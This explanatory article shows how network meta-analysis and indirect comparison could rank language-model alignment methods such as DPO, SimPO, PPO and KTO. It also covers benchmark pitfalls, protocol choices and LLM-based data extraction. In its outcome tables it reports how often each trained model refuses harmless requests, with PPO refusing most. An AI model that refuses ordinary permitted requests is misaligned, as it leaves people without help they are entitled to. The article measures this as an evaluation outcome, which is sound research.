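# Comparing AI alignment methods across studies by indirect comparison and network meta-analysis

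## Why results from different papers cannot be read side by side

Alignment methods are procedures for making a language model behave as people want. Some change the model's weights in training, while others change only how the model produces its answers. Many methods now exist, but a typical paper tests a new one against only a few older ones, on a model and benchmark its authors chose, so for many pairs of methods nobody has tested which is better. Network meta-analysis is a statistical technique, developed in medicine, for estimating these missing comparisons. If some studies compare treatments A and B, and others compare A and C, the technique estimates the difference between B and C from how each compares with A.

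Indirect comparison uses the difference between two methods within the same study. A method's score, taken out of its paper, is close to useless for this purpose because of how the methods work and how researchers score them.

### The methods in brief

A language model that has only been pretrained does little more than continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model that received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect example answers and train the model to imitate them token by token. Most other methods start from an SFT model, so SFT is also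 a common baseline.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two steps. People, or a model standing in for them, choose between pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The standard assumption here is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

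$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to generate answers that get high reward. A penalty with weight $\beta$ grows as the model diverges from a reference model, normally the SFT model from which this training started.

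Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. For any given reward, the best model under the penalized objective has a known formula, and turning that formula round expresses the reward through the model itself: $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on preference pairs. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for the reference model, it is

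$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

DPO has many variants, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the losses of the best known. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance from a fixed margin, to reduce DPO's tendency to overfit when the preferences in the data all agree. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage without a reference model. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model. It uses the average log probability per token as the reward, and its loss includes a target margin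 by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's.

Inference-time methods do not change the model's weights. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one to return.

### How papers score a method

Where a task has right answers, as in mathematics or programming, papers can report accuracy. For open-ended requests, they often report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge, commonly another language model, prefers the model's answer to an opponent's. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced the method of that name, reports results on three benchmarks for such requests. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge, and yields a raw win rate and one adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and uses the same judge,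 but its opponent is an older GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions and no opponent, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

A win rate depends on the method, the prompts, the opponent, the judge, the training data and the starting checkpoint (the exact model to which the method was applied). Comparing win rates from two papers means comparing all of these at once.

### What a 44 and a 40 have in common

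Meng and colleagues ran their methods from four checkpoints, which lets a reader see how much the starting point matters. For the two "Base" checkpoints they did the SFT themselves on open data. The two "Instruct" checkpoints are chat models as Mistral and Meta released them. These are some of the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
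|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

In the last column, SimPO leads DPO by 44.7 to 40.3. One team trained both models from the same weights and scored them with the same judge against the same opponent, so the 4.4-point gap is evidence about the methods. If DPO's 40.3 had appeared in one paper and the only paper on SimPO had used Mistral-Base, a reader would have seen 40.3 for DPO and 21.5 for SimPO and concluded that DPO was better. Llama-3-Instruct as Meta released it scores 26.0, which is higher than SimPO's score from either Base checkpoint.

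The five preference methods' scores span 10 to 16 points within any one column of the table, and each method's score varies by 16 to 25 points across its row. The checkpoint does not explain all of the variation across a row, because Meng and colleagues also built new preference pairs for the Instruct models from the models' own answers. They credit both the better starting models and the better data. The table is consistent with Lambert's view that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the initial model and the data.

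The other parts of the setup can distort a comparison just as much. SimPO's Llama-3-Instruct model has a length-controlled win rate of 44.7, a raw win rate of 40.5 on the same benchmark, and 33.8 on Arena-Hard, so a 44 in one paper and a 40 in another could come from the same model. The choice of judge also matters. On MT-Bench, DPO's Llama-3-Instruct model gets 7.0 from GPT-4 Turbo and 8.0 from GPT-4, while all ten methods that Meng and colleagues tried on that checkpoint score within 0.4 of each other under either judge. Even "SFT" does not mean the same thing across the top row of the table. Meng and colleagues say they do not know whether the released Instruct models had only supervised fine-tuning or full RLHF, and call them SFT models for simplicity.

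Some of the problem would remain even if every paper used the same checkpoint and benchmark. Lambert cites the Olmo 3 project, an effort to build fully open models, which found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most post-training evaluations with the setup held fixed. Different prompts or sampling settings can shift scores further.

It is harder to say how often this misleads people about alignment methods, but a related area of research has been audited. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) re-examined 20 studies of the abilities that language models lose under compression and other damage. At least 12 headline conclusions shrank, vanished or reversed after correction or in a like-for-like comparison. Comparing numbers from different settings was one of five recurring faults, so the count of 12 does not measure that fault alone.

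### The simple indirect comparison

If differences within a paper are the trustworthy part, we can compare methods across papers by combining those differences. The rule for doing so goes back to a 1997 paper by Bucher and colleagues. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the Cochrane organization's handbook on writing medical reviews, illustrates it with trials that compare dietary advice from a dietitian with advice from a doctor, and other trials that compare the dietitian with a nurse. Because both sets of trials include the dietitian, reviewers can combine their results to compare the doctor with the nurse indirectly.

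Write $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\theta_C$ for how well three methods do from one checkpoint, with one set of prompts and one judge. The effect of B over A is $d_{AB} = \theta_B - \theta_A$, and the effect of C over A is $d_{AC} = \theta_C - \theta_A$. Subtracting the first from the second removes A:

$$d_{BC} = \theta_C - \theta_B = d_{AC} - d_{AB}$$

The two effects on the right may come from different papers, provided that each would have come out the same, on average, in the other paper's setting. Statisticians call this condition transitivity. The effects subtract, but the uncertainties accumulate. If the two estimates are independent, as they normally are when they come from separate papers, then

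$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat d_{BC}) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat d_{AC}) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat d_{AB})$$

and the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that sum.

An invented example shows the size of things. It uses the log-odds scale, on which a win rate $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the effect of one method over another is the difference of two such values, the log odds ratio. One paper finds that B beats A by 0.50, with a standard error (SE) of 0.10. Another finds that C beats A by 0.30, with an SE of 0.15. The effect of C over B is then

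$$0.30 - 0.50 = -0.20, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.18$$

with an interval from −0.55 to 0.15. C's odds of winning are about 0.82 times B's, so B is probably the better method. Yet the interval includes zero, although each of the two original effects was at least two standard errors away from it. Indirect evidence is expensive in this way. If all studies are equally precise, it takes four of them, two on each side of the bridge, to match a single direct study of B against C.

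The evidence on PPO and SimPO lacks a direct comparison. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared PPO directly with DPO on tasks from dialogue to code generation and found PPO ahead in every case. Meng and colleagues found SimPO ahead of DPO, noted that others had already compared DPO with PPO at length, and left the comparison of PPO with SimPO to future work. Because both methods beat DPO, these findings alone cannot rank them. Ranking them would require the size of each method's lead over DPO on a common scale, with its standard error, and some reason to think the two sets of experiments were alike.

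### Why averaging each method's scores is wrong

Chaimani and colleagues say that pooling single arms "should not be used". An arm is one treatment's results within a study, and pooling single arms means averaging every score for B, averaging every score for C, and comparing the two averages. This uses more of the literature because the studies don't need a shared baseline.

The algebra shows why. Let paper 1 contain A and B, let paper 2 contain A and C, and let a superscript mark the paper. The shortcut computes

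$$\theta_C^{(2)} - \theta_B^{(1)} = \left(d_{AC} - d_{AB}\right) + \left(\theta_A^{(2)} - \theta_A^{(1)}\right)$$

The first bracket is the indirect comparison. The second is the difference between the two papers' baselines, which has nothing to do with B or C.

Continuing the invented example, suppose that paper 1 used a weak checkpoint on which A wins 12% of the time and B 18%, while paper 2 used a strong one on which A wins 38% and C 45%. Up to rounding, these win rates give the effects of 0.50 and 0.30 above. Read side by side, C's 45% beats B's 18% by 1.30 on the log-odds scale. The difference between the checkpoints contributes 1.50 to that lead, and the difference between the methods contributes −0.20. Using more prompts would shrink the standard error around 1.30 but would not remove the bias from the checkpoints. Averaging over many papers helps only if B and C were tested on equally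 strong checkpoints, and a method that came out two years later will usually have been tested on better ones.

*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, a 2025 review, contains such averages. It gives GPT-4 a pooled accuracy of 82.7% from 45 results and LLaMA-70B 82.4% from a single result. The similar figures could mean that the models are equally good, or that LLaMA-70B was tested on an easy exam. GPT-4's score on the same exam would help show which is true, but the pooled figure doesn't report it separately.

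### Trying the rule on a real table

Meng and colleagues' results allow a small check of the rule, because they hold the direct answer as well. Pretend that one paper had tested DPO against SFT on one checkpoint, that another had tested SimPO against SFT on a different checkpoint, and that nobody had ever put SimPO and DPO together. Converting the win rates above to log odds (a simplification, since a length-controlled win rate is an adjusted figure and no longer a plain share of wins) gives these effects:

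| Effect (log odds ratio) | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 0.66 | 0.57 | 1.21 | 0.65 |
| SimPO over SFT | 1.09 | 0.83 | 1.45 | 0.83 |
| SimPO over DPO (direct) | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

SimPO's result from one checkpoint can be paired with DPO's result from a different checkpoint in twelve ways. When the raw scores are compared, SimPO is ahead in only seven of these pairs, and its apparent advantage over DPO ranges from −0.90 to 1.51. When both methods are compared on the same checkpoint, the advantage is always between 0.18 and 0.43. An indirect comparison, which first measures each method against SFT on its own checkpoint, puts SimPO ahead in nine pairs and narrows the range to between −0.38 and 0.88.

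These estimates are better but still not good, and the remaining error clearly comes from one checkpoint, Llama-3-Base. DPO's gain over SFT there is about twice its gain on any other checkpoint, and SimPO's gain is also largest there, so any chain that takes one of its two comparisons from Llama-3-Base gives a poor estimate. All three estimates with the wrong sign come from such chains. The six chains among the other three checkpoints give estimates from 0.17 to 0.52, close to the direct answers. Subtracting the baseline corrects for checkpoints that raise or lower every score together, but not for a checkpoint that changes how much a method helps, which transitivity assumes does not happen. This was also an easy test, because the team, the judge and the standard of tuning were the same throughout.

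### From medicine to machine learning

The James Lind Library, which publishes on the history of fair tests in medicine, traces the technique to Eddy's Confidence Profile Method of 1989. Eddy and two co-authors explained the principle with test scores. If you know how Tom's score compares with George's, and George's with Bill's, you can work out how Tom's compares with Bill's. In 1996 Higgins and Whitehead used one model to compare three options for preventing bleeding in cirrhosis (beta-blockers, an injection treatment called sclerotherapy, and a control), so that trials of each pair made the estimates for the other pairs more precise. Bucher's method of indirect comparison followed in 1997. Lumley's 2002 paper named network meta-analysis and introduced a way to estimate the uncertainty of differences that no trial had measured, but the method could handle only trials with two arms. Lu and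 Ades removed that limit in 2004.

Doctors were slow to adopt the method at first. One search found only seven published systematic reviews that had used it by July 2007. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, Welton and colleagues, 2024) reports a bibliometric count of some 2,850 publications by 2018, and says the method had by then become a core part of decisions about which treatments health services pay for. Ades and colleagues treat Bucher's calculation as the smallest case of a network meta-analysis. They also report continuing doubts about the method. When Britain's guideline agency drafted recommendations for treating depression, 23 members of Parliament signed a motion calling the method flawed, and 45 organizations pressed the agency not to rely on it. Ades and colleagues defend the method, but they think the main danger is variation between trials of the same comparison,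 which its users have tolerated too easily.

Machine learning has mostly done without systematic reviews and meta-analyses. Henderson and Brunskill (2018), in *Distilling Information from a Flood*, proposed that the field borrow both from medicine. They observed that most machine learning papers compare a new algorithm with baselines, and that many papers share the same baselines, which is the structure an indirect comparison needs. They left open what the machine learning equivalent of a medical meta-analysis would be. They also acknowledged that few venues would publish such work and that the field values new methods more than careful synthesis of old ones.

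Researchers have combined results across papers in some areas. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) draws on 27,723 results from 885 papers and finds that many papers report no result better than the best recorded score for a plain neural network, especially on older, text-heavy datasets. It compares scores reported in different papers, which is easier to defend when the dataset is fixed than when each paper picks its own checkpoint and judge.

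Medical journals have published network meta-analyses of language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, combined 168 studies covering 35,896 questions and 3,063 clinical cases, and excluded studies that tested only one model. This review and the licensing-exam review, another network meta-analysis, compare finished products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Each product is the result of a long and mostly secret training process, so neither review can show what DPO or PPO contributed.

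Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the open web up to December 2026 found no published network meta-analysis of alignment methods. Readers can instead use surveys or experiments that run several methods together. Surveys such as Raheja and Pochhi's draw on more than 50 papers and end with advice on which method to choose, but their contribution is a theory of how the methods relate. Meng and colleagues ran several methods together, as did Janiak, Moska and colleagues in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, which compares PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on five qualities, including factuality, safety and diversity. Such experiments are the best available evidence on the pairs of methods they include and the best raw material for a network meta-analysis, but each covers only one team's checkpoints and judges.

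### No patients and no randomization

An important difference between alignment papers and clinical trials is how they make the compared groups alike. Patients in a trial differ from one another, and random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in outcome can be attributed to the treatment. In an alignment paper, both arms start from copies of the same weights and answer the same prompts, so they match exactly in those two respects.

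Other factors are less well controlled. Researchers decide how long to search for good settings for each arm, and they have a stake in one of the arms. An AlpacaEval 2 comparison also uses 805 prompts but often only one checkpoint, so it can measure performance across prompts precisely while providing little evidence of how the method would perform from another starting point, as the Llama-3-Base example above shows.

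Chaimani and colleagues point out that an indirect comparison is observational evidence even when every trial in it is randomized, because nobody randomly assigned the trials to comparisons. Indirect comparisons of alignment methods have the same weakness, because checkpoints are not randomly assigned to papers.

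## Setting the question and collecting the results

Anyone who combines papers from such different settings has to choose carefully what to combine. Most of those choices come before any calculation and belong in a written protocol, because someone who has already seen the win rates can easily settle on rules that favor a preferred method. Medicine has established guidance for this stage, but its application to alignment methods below is a proposal.

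### Stating the target

"Which alignment method is best?" is too broad to answer. A usable question specifies the checkpoints, the training data and the purpose. Suppose a team has 60,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and an open chat model of about 8 billion parameters. It wants to know which preference method will make the model most helpful in open-ended conversation. The team can then exclude papers on competition mathematics and give less weight to papers on much larger models.

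To check that the target and the methods fit together, Chaimani and colleagues use the principle that any patient eligible for the review should be eligible for every treatment in it. Their counterexample is a network of four chemotherapy regimens, in which A suits stage I and stage II cancer, B and C suit only stage I, and D suits only stage II. Trials connect all four through A, but comparing D with B is meaningless because no patient is eligible for both.

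KTO could be in the position of regimen A. It doesn't need pairs, so researchers can run it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as well as on paired data. If some papers compare KTO with DPO on pairs, and others compare KTO with a method built for ratings on ratings data, then DPO and that method can be compared indirectly through KTO. But a team with only ratings can't use DPO, so the estimate would compare two methods that the team can't choose between.

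Chaimani and colleagues use the term "decision set" for the methods the team would choose between, which here might be DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. A network may also contain a supplementary set, included only to connect the others. Medical reviews often include placebo for this reason, even though it is not a treatment option. The SFT model serves the same purpose in alignment papers. Defining this node as "the starting checkpoint with no further training" helps because the definition then holds in every paper, however the checkpoint was trained. The checkpoint's training history is recorded as a feature of the study.

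Older methods can also serve as links, but each addition brings in papers that may differ from the rest. Chaimani and colleagues advise adding a supplementary method only when its value outweighs that risk, and they expect such methods to be most valuable in sparse networks. A network of alignment methods will probably be sparse.

### When two runs of DPO are the same method

In network meta-analysis, a node is one method as the analyst defines it, and the name in a results table is not enough to define it. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) counts more than 20 variants of DPO, and even for plain DPO, each team chooses its own penalty weight, learning rate and data set.

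Combining variants into one node gives the node more papers, but the average may not describe any single variant. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran DPO and four of its variants on Llama-3-8B. On AlpacaEval 2, plain DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 19.2%, and the variants had 16.6%, 19.5%, 19.6% and 22.7%, the highest being for the paper's own method. SimPO, at 19.7%, fell within that range. If the whole DPO family were one node, whether SimPO beats DPO would depend mostly on which variants the papers included.

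Splitting creates the opposite problem, because a new variant usually appears first in a paper by the people who proposed it. If every variant gets its own node, many nodes will be connected to the network by only one comparison, run by a team with a stake in the result. Chaimani and colleagues recommend setting criteria, ideally in advance, that make the treatments within a node as similar as possible and the nodes as different as possible. They cite a review of electronic programs for quitting smoking. The reviewers asked experts what was likely to matter, settled on two features (whether the advice was tailored to the user, and whether it came through one channel or several), and sorted a long list of programs into five categories.

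For preference methods, the two features could be the loss function and the sequence of training stages, which matters for ORPO. Its designers meant it to replace supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but Meng and colleagues started it from the same SFT checkpoints as the other methods and found that this worked better than starting from the base model. ORPO from a base model and ORPO from an SFT model should therefore be separate nodes. The starting point is also worth checking when results conflict. On Llama-3-8B, Meng and colleagues report 12.2% for ORPO and 6.2% for SFT, while Qu and colleagues report 6.4% and 6.8%. Inference-time methods need a third feature, the amount of computation, since best-of-4 and best-of-64 are different treatments.

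When DPO variants have the same stages and similar losses, an experiment can help decide whether they belong in the same node. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* describes an experiment that ran 20 DPO variants in a single codebase on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five random seeds each. Variants whose results cannot be distinguished in such an experiment can reasonably share a node.

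The preference data is a harder case. Meng and colleagues trained on Llama-3-Instruct's own answers twice, using a reward model called PairRM to pick the better and worse answers and later a stronger one called ArmoRM. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, reprint the later scores, so the two sets can stand side by side. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, with the same checkpoint, judge and opponent:

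| Labels from | ORPO | KTO | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 28.5 | 33.1 | 35.6 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| ArmoRM | 38.1 | 34.1 | 46.8 | 48.2 | 53.7 |

SimPO's lead over DPO grows only slightly, from 4.4 points to 5.5. But KTO gains only one point from the better labels while ORPO gains almost ten, which puts ORPO ahead of KTO. Splitting every method by the source of its labels would create ten nodes instead of five, with very few papers to connect them. It seems better to keep one node per method and record the label source as a feature of the study, since methods compared within a paper normally share the same labels. A later analysis can then test whether the label source changes the effects.

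### Choosing the outcome

An alignment method can make a model more helpful but less truthful, or safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests. The protocol therefore has to name the outcome before anyone looks at the results. Janiak and colleagues show how much the choice of outcome matters.

They started from LLaMA-7B, an early open model, used supervised fine-tuning to train it on instructions, and then trained copies with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of instruction and safety data. A larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, judged most of the results by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Factuality and conciseness are the percentages of answers that the judge rated at least as good as the reference. Diversity averages three measures of how much 16 answers to one prompt differ. Proactivity measures whether a model that refuses a harmful request also offers a constructive alternative.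 The safety score combines a general rating of harmlessness with two error rates, which are also shown separately because they tend to move in opposite directions. The figures come from test sets unlike the training data (805 AlpacaEval prompts and 700 harmful BeaverTails prompts), with answers sampled at temperature 1.0. All scores range from 0 to 100, and lower is better in the last two columns.

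| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Diversity | Proactivity | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.5 | 48.7 | 53.6 | 9.9 | 58.1 | 1.4 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 25.6 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 31.9 | 50.0 | 36.8 | 28.6 | 0.9 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 44.1 | 55.9 | 22.7 | 41.6 | 1.7 |

Each of the four preference methods ranks first on at least one measure, so an overall ranking by "alignment" would depend on how someone weighted the measures. DPO answers the fewest harmful requests but is the least concise, which fits the paper's remark that it tends to write long answers. PPO is the most concise but refuses the most harmless requests.

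Some gaps in the table are more reliable than others. KTO's lead over DPO on factuality is 0.7 points, well within the noise for 805 prompts. The refusal rates are based on only a few cases (0.9% of 805 prompts is about seven), and ordinary requests give a model little reason to refuse. The judge is also more accurate on some of these tasks than on others. Three human annotators checked it on answers from four other models, marking each answer as a loss or not a loss against the reference. They agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on whether a model had wrongly answered a harmful request, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness, compared with 50% expected by chance.

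Composite scores need care because a network built on them would carry over each team's own weighting. In Janiak and colleagues' safety score, the harmlessness rating nearly duplicates the rate of harmful requests answered (for DPO the two error rates are 12.1% and 11.0%), so harmful answers count roughly twice and needless refusals once. PPO therefore comes second, at 86.2 to DPO's 91.7, even though it refuses harmless requests most often.

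The ordering by safety also depends on the model. Janiak and colleagues repeated part of the study on Qwen2, another open model, and the order of DPO and KTO reversed. On one set of harmful prompts, LLaMA-7B answered 11.0% after DPO and 28.6% after KTO, while Qwen2 answered 42.4% after DPO and 16.9% after KTO. The order also reversed on the other two sets, although the paper describes the trade-offs as consistent across the two models. Chaimani and colleagues warn that a study feature may change the effect on one outcome and not on another, so reviewers may have to judge the similarity of studies separately for each outcome.

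The safest plan is to name one primary outcome, analyze each other outcome in its own network and never average the outcomes together. For the team with the chat model, the primary outcome could be the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the secondary outcomes could be how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The win rate is convenient because papers on preference losses tend to report it, but a network of win rates only compares helpfulness as judged by one model and doesn't show whether the resulting model is safe.

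### Searching and deciding what to include

Searching by method name is unreliable when methods have dozens of variants. One can instead start from a few central papers and follow citations in both directions, as Ritzert did for *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*. For preference methods, the papers that introduced DPO and SimPO would be natural starting points. Ritzert found that only about 80% of papers from three major machine learning conferences between 2022 and 2024 were on the preprint server arXiv, so searching preprints alone is not enough.

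Four inclusion rules would suit the example question:

- The paper tests at least two of the nodes.
- Both start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data.
- The same judge scores both against the same opponent.
- The paper gives a number for the chosen outcome.

The rule about data excludes more comparisons than one might expect. For *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) rebuilt three of the public data sets released by Meng and colleagues so that each prompt had one winning answer and three losing ones, since their method can use the extra answers. If a baseline trained only on the original pairs, its gap to the new method would reflect the additional data as well as the loss function. Janiak and colleagues' comparisons with SFT have a similar problem. They trained the SFT model only on instructions but trained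 the other four models on safety data as well, so the gains over SFT mix the effect of the method with the effect of the data. They say they did this on purpose, to isolate what the safety data adds. Their comparisons among the four preference methods can enter a network, but a network on safety should leave out their comparisons with SFT.

Once the inclusion rules are fixed, the team includes every paper that meets them, even papers on pairs of methods it finds uninteresting. Chaimani and colleagues warn that leaving out particular comparisons without a stated reason can bias the result.

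### What to record for each score

A score is useful only with the conditions that produced it, so the extraction sheet should record the starting checkpoint, the training data, the tuning effort, the judge and its version, the opponent, the number of prompts, the number of training seeds, the decoding settings and who ran each baseline.

Studies that report the same benchmark may use different judges and opponents. Meng and colleagues ran AlpacaEval 2 with a fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. *ConfPO* (2025) used the same checkpoints and data but a different configuration of the GPT-4 Turbo judge, chosen because it agrees better with people. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) ran AlpacaEval 2 with a GPT-4o opponent and a judge recorded as "GPT-4o-latest", a label that can refer to different models at different times. *SLIME* (2026) found Arena-Hard's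 default opponent too strong for 4-billion-parameter models and replaced its answers with those of one such model, Gemma3-4B-it.

Li and Xu's results show that changing the judge can change a method's measured gain. They introduced UIDPO, which rewards a model for how it spreads information across an answer, and compared it with their own rerun of SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SimPO led by 51.9% to 49.0% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but UIDPO led by 63.2% to 60.8% with Llama-3.3-70B. Li and Xu put the error in such scores at about 2.5 points either way, so the reversal could be chance. However, the starting checkpoint's score rose from 26.0% to 45.8% with the Llama judge, and SimPO's gain over it fell from 26 points to 15.

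Tuning may have contributed to that reversal. UIDPO's setting was the best of a dozen that Li and Xu tried on the same prompts with the Llama judge, while SimPO used its inventors' published parameters. Nothing here suggests bad faith, but the sheet needs a field for tuning to record this difference. That field would also show that Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's penalty after seeing false refusals rise on an evaluation set, which matters to anyone using their refusal rates. Seeds and decoding settings need their own fields too. For example, PPO's refusal rate on harmless AlpacaEval prompts was 0.9% at temperature 0.1 and 5.2% at temperature 1.0.

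The protocol should also specify what to do when a paper reports inconsistent results. At temperature 0.1, PPO's conciseness on AlpacaEval is 58% in one of Janiak and colleagues' tables but 17% when calculated from another. In their Qwen2 results, two cells of the SFT row appear to be swapped. A sensible rule is to write to the authors, keep both values on the sheet until they reply, and run the analysis both ways if they don't.

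### Scores copied from earlier papers

Training ten baselines takes a lot of compute, so authors often reprint scores from an earlier paper. In one table, Li and Xu list results for UIDPO and their rerun of SimPO alongside eight rows reprinted from Meng and colleagues. They explain that this setup lets them compare UIDPO with SimPO directly "and indirectly with all the other preference optimization methods" in the earlier experiments. Network meta-analysis formalizes this kind of indirect comparison.

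A copied score carries no new evidence, and an analyst who misses the copying will count the original experiment again. If $k$ papers reprint one comparison with standard error $s$, and the analysis treats them as independent, the combined standard error comes out as

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With four copies, the apparent uncertainty halves although nobody has run anything new. The most popular source of baselines would also dominate the network.

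Copying causes a second problem. Comparing a new method's score with a copied baseline means comparing results from two studies, even though both numbers appear in one table. Li and Xu reran SimPO with the same parameters and the same judge and got 51.9%, where Meng and colleagues had reported 53.7%. That 1.8-point gap between two runs of one method is larger than UIDPO's 0.8-point lead over the copied DPO score.

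The rule is therefore to trace every copied score to its source, enter it once under the paper that ran the experiment, and use only reruns as baselines for new methods. A new method with only copied baselines has no within-study comparison, so it stays out of the main analysis. The sheet has to record the origin of each cell, not just each row. In Li and Xu's main table, the row for the untrained checkpoint combines two AlpacaEval 2 scores from Meng and colleagues with scores from Li and Xu's own judging. Captions can mislead too. The caption above the table with the eight copied rows attributes all the scores to the SimPO paper, including the two that Li and Xu produced. Scores that match another paper's to the last decimal may have been copied.

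Reruns are not fully independent either. *ConfPO* used SFT checkpoints and preference data that Meng and colleagues had released. Its experiments are new, but they give little evidence of how the methods would perform with other checkpoints or data.

### Letting a language model do the extraction

Language models can extract results from tables far faster than people can. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, used GPT-4o to build LLMEvalDB, a database of 18,127 results from 1,737 papers. Their program searched the source files of preprints for tables with results for four well-known commercial models, copied each result into a fixed set of fields, and filled in missing details from the rest of the paper. This took a day and cost less than $500. Experts working by hand needed almost eight minutes per table, or about 350 hours for the whole database.

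Two doctoral students checked 40 of the records. They found the model name and the metric right every time, the score 98.8% of the time, the dataset name and the number of worked examples in the prompt 95% of the time, and the prompting method 86.3% of the time. Even a perfect result on 40 records is compatible with an error rate of about 7%. Half of all records lacked the number of worked examples and 30% lacked the prompting method, and the checks suggest that the papers had not reported them. Park and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models because differences between fine-tuning methods would have made controlled comparison across studies much harder. LLMEvalDB therefore contains almost no data that could be used in a network of training methods.

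Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, found much worse performance. They gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL 52 papers from five fields, including medicine and civil engineering, and asked for progressively more complete records. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted records that are correct with the share of true records that the model found. F1 was 0.70 for a single fact such as sample size, 0.26 for a pair of variables, and 0.21 for the pair with its statistical method. For the complete record, including effect size and conditions, it was 0.00 for both models. That score is hard to reconcile with the paper's error analysis, which reports that the models found between 32% and 45% of the complete records, so the steep decline is more trustworthy than the final score of zero.

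Most of the errors were mistakes in matching pieces of information to each other. In tasks involving pairs of variables, 15.5% of the wrong answers swapped cause and outcome. In the two most demanding tasks, 21.6% of the wrong answers named a real pair of variables but attached it to the wrong method, effect or condition. Tan and D'Souza also found that the models did worse on papers with many results, and even worse when they received all the papers of a field at once.

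In Ritzert's tests for the graph-learning leaderboard, published in November 2026, six other models extracted results from ten papers. Excluding one dataset with confusing units, the models' values differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons. The models differed mainly in which rows they extracted and what they called the methods. Some skipped variants of a method because they classified them as ablations, which are experiments that remove one component to measure its effect. Checked against a human reading of ten papers, the full pipeline was correct on 99.2% of the results it extracted, but it found only 63.9% of the results it should have.

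These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Copying a number from a benchmark table is easy because the layout already links it to a method and a dataset, whereas in Tan and D'Souza's papers the model often had to work out the connections among dozens of reported associations. Tan and D'Souza also counted a record as correct only if every field was, so even a low error rate in each field could make many records wrong. If errors in different fields were independent, Park and colleagues' six accuracy figures would imply that only about 77% of their records were correct in every field. Deciding which rows to include is a separate task that depends on the purpose of the analysis.

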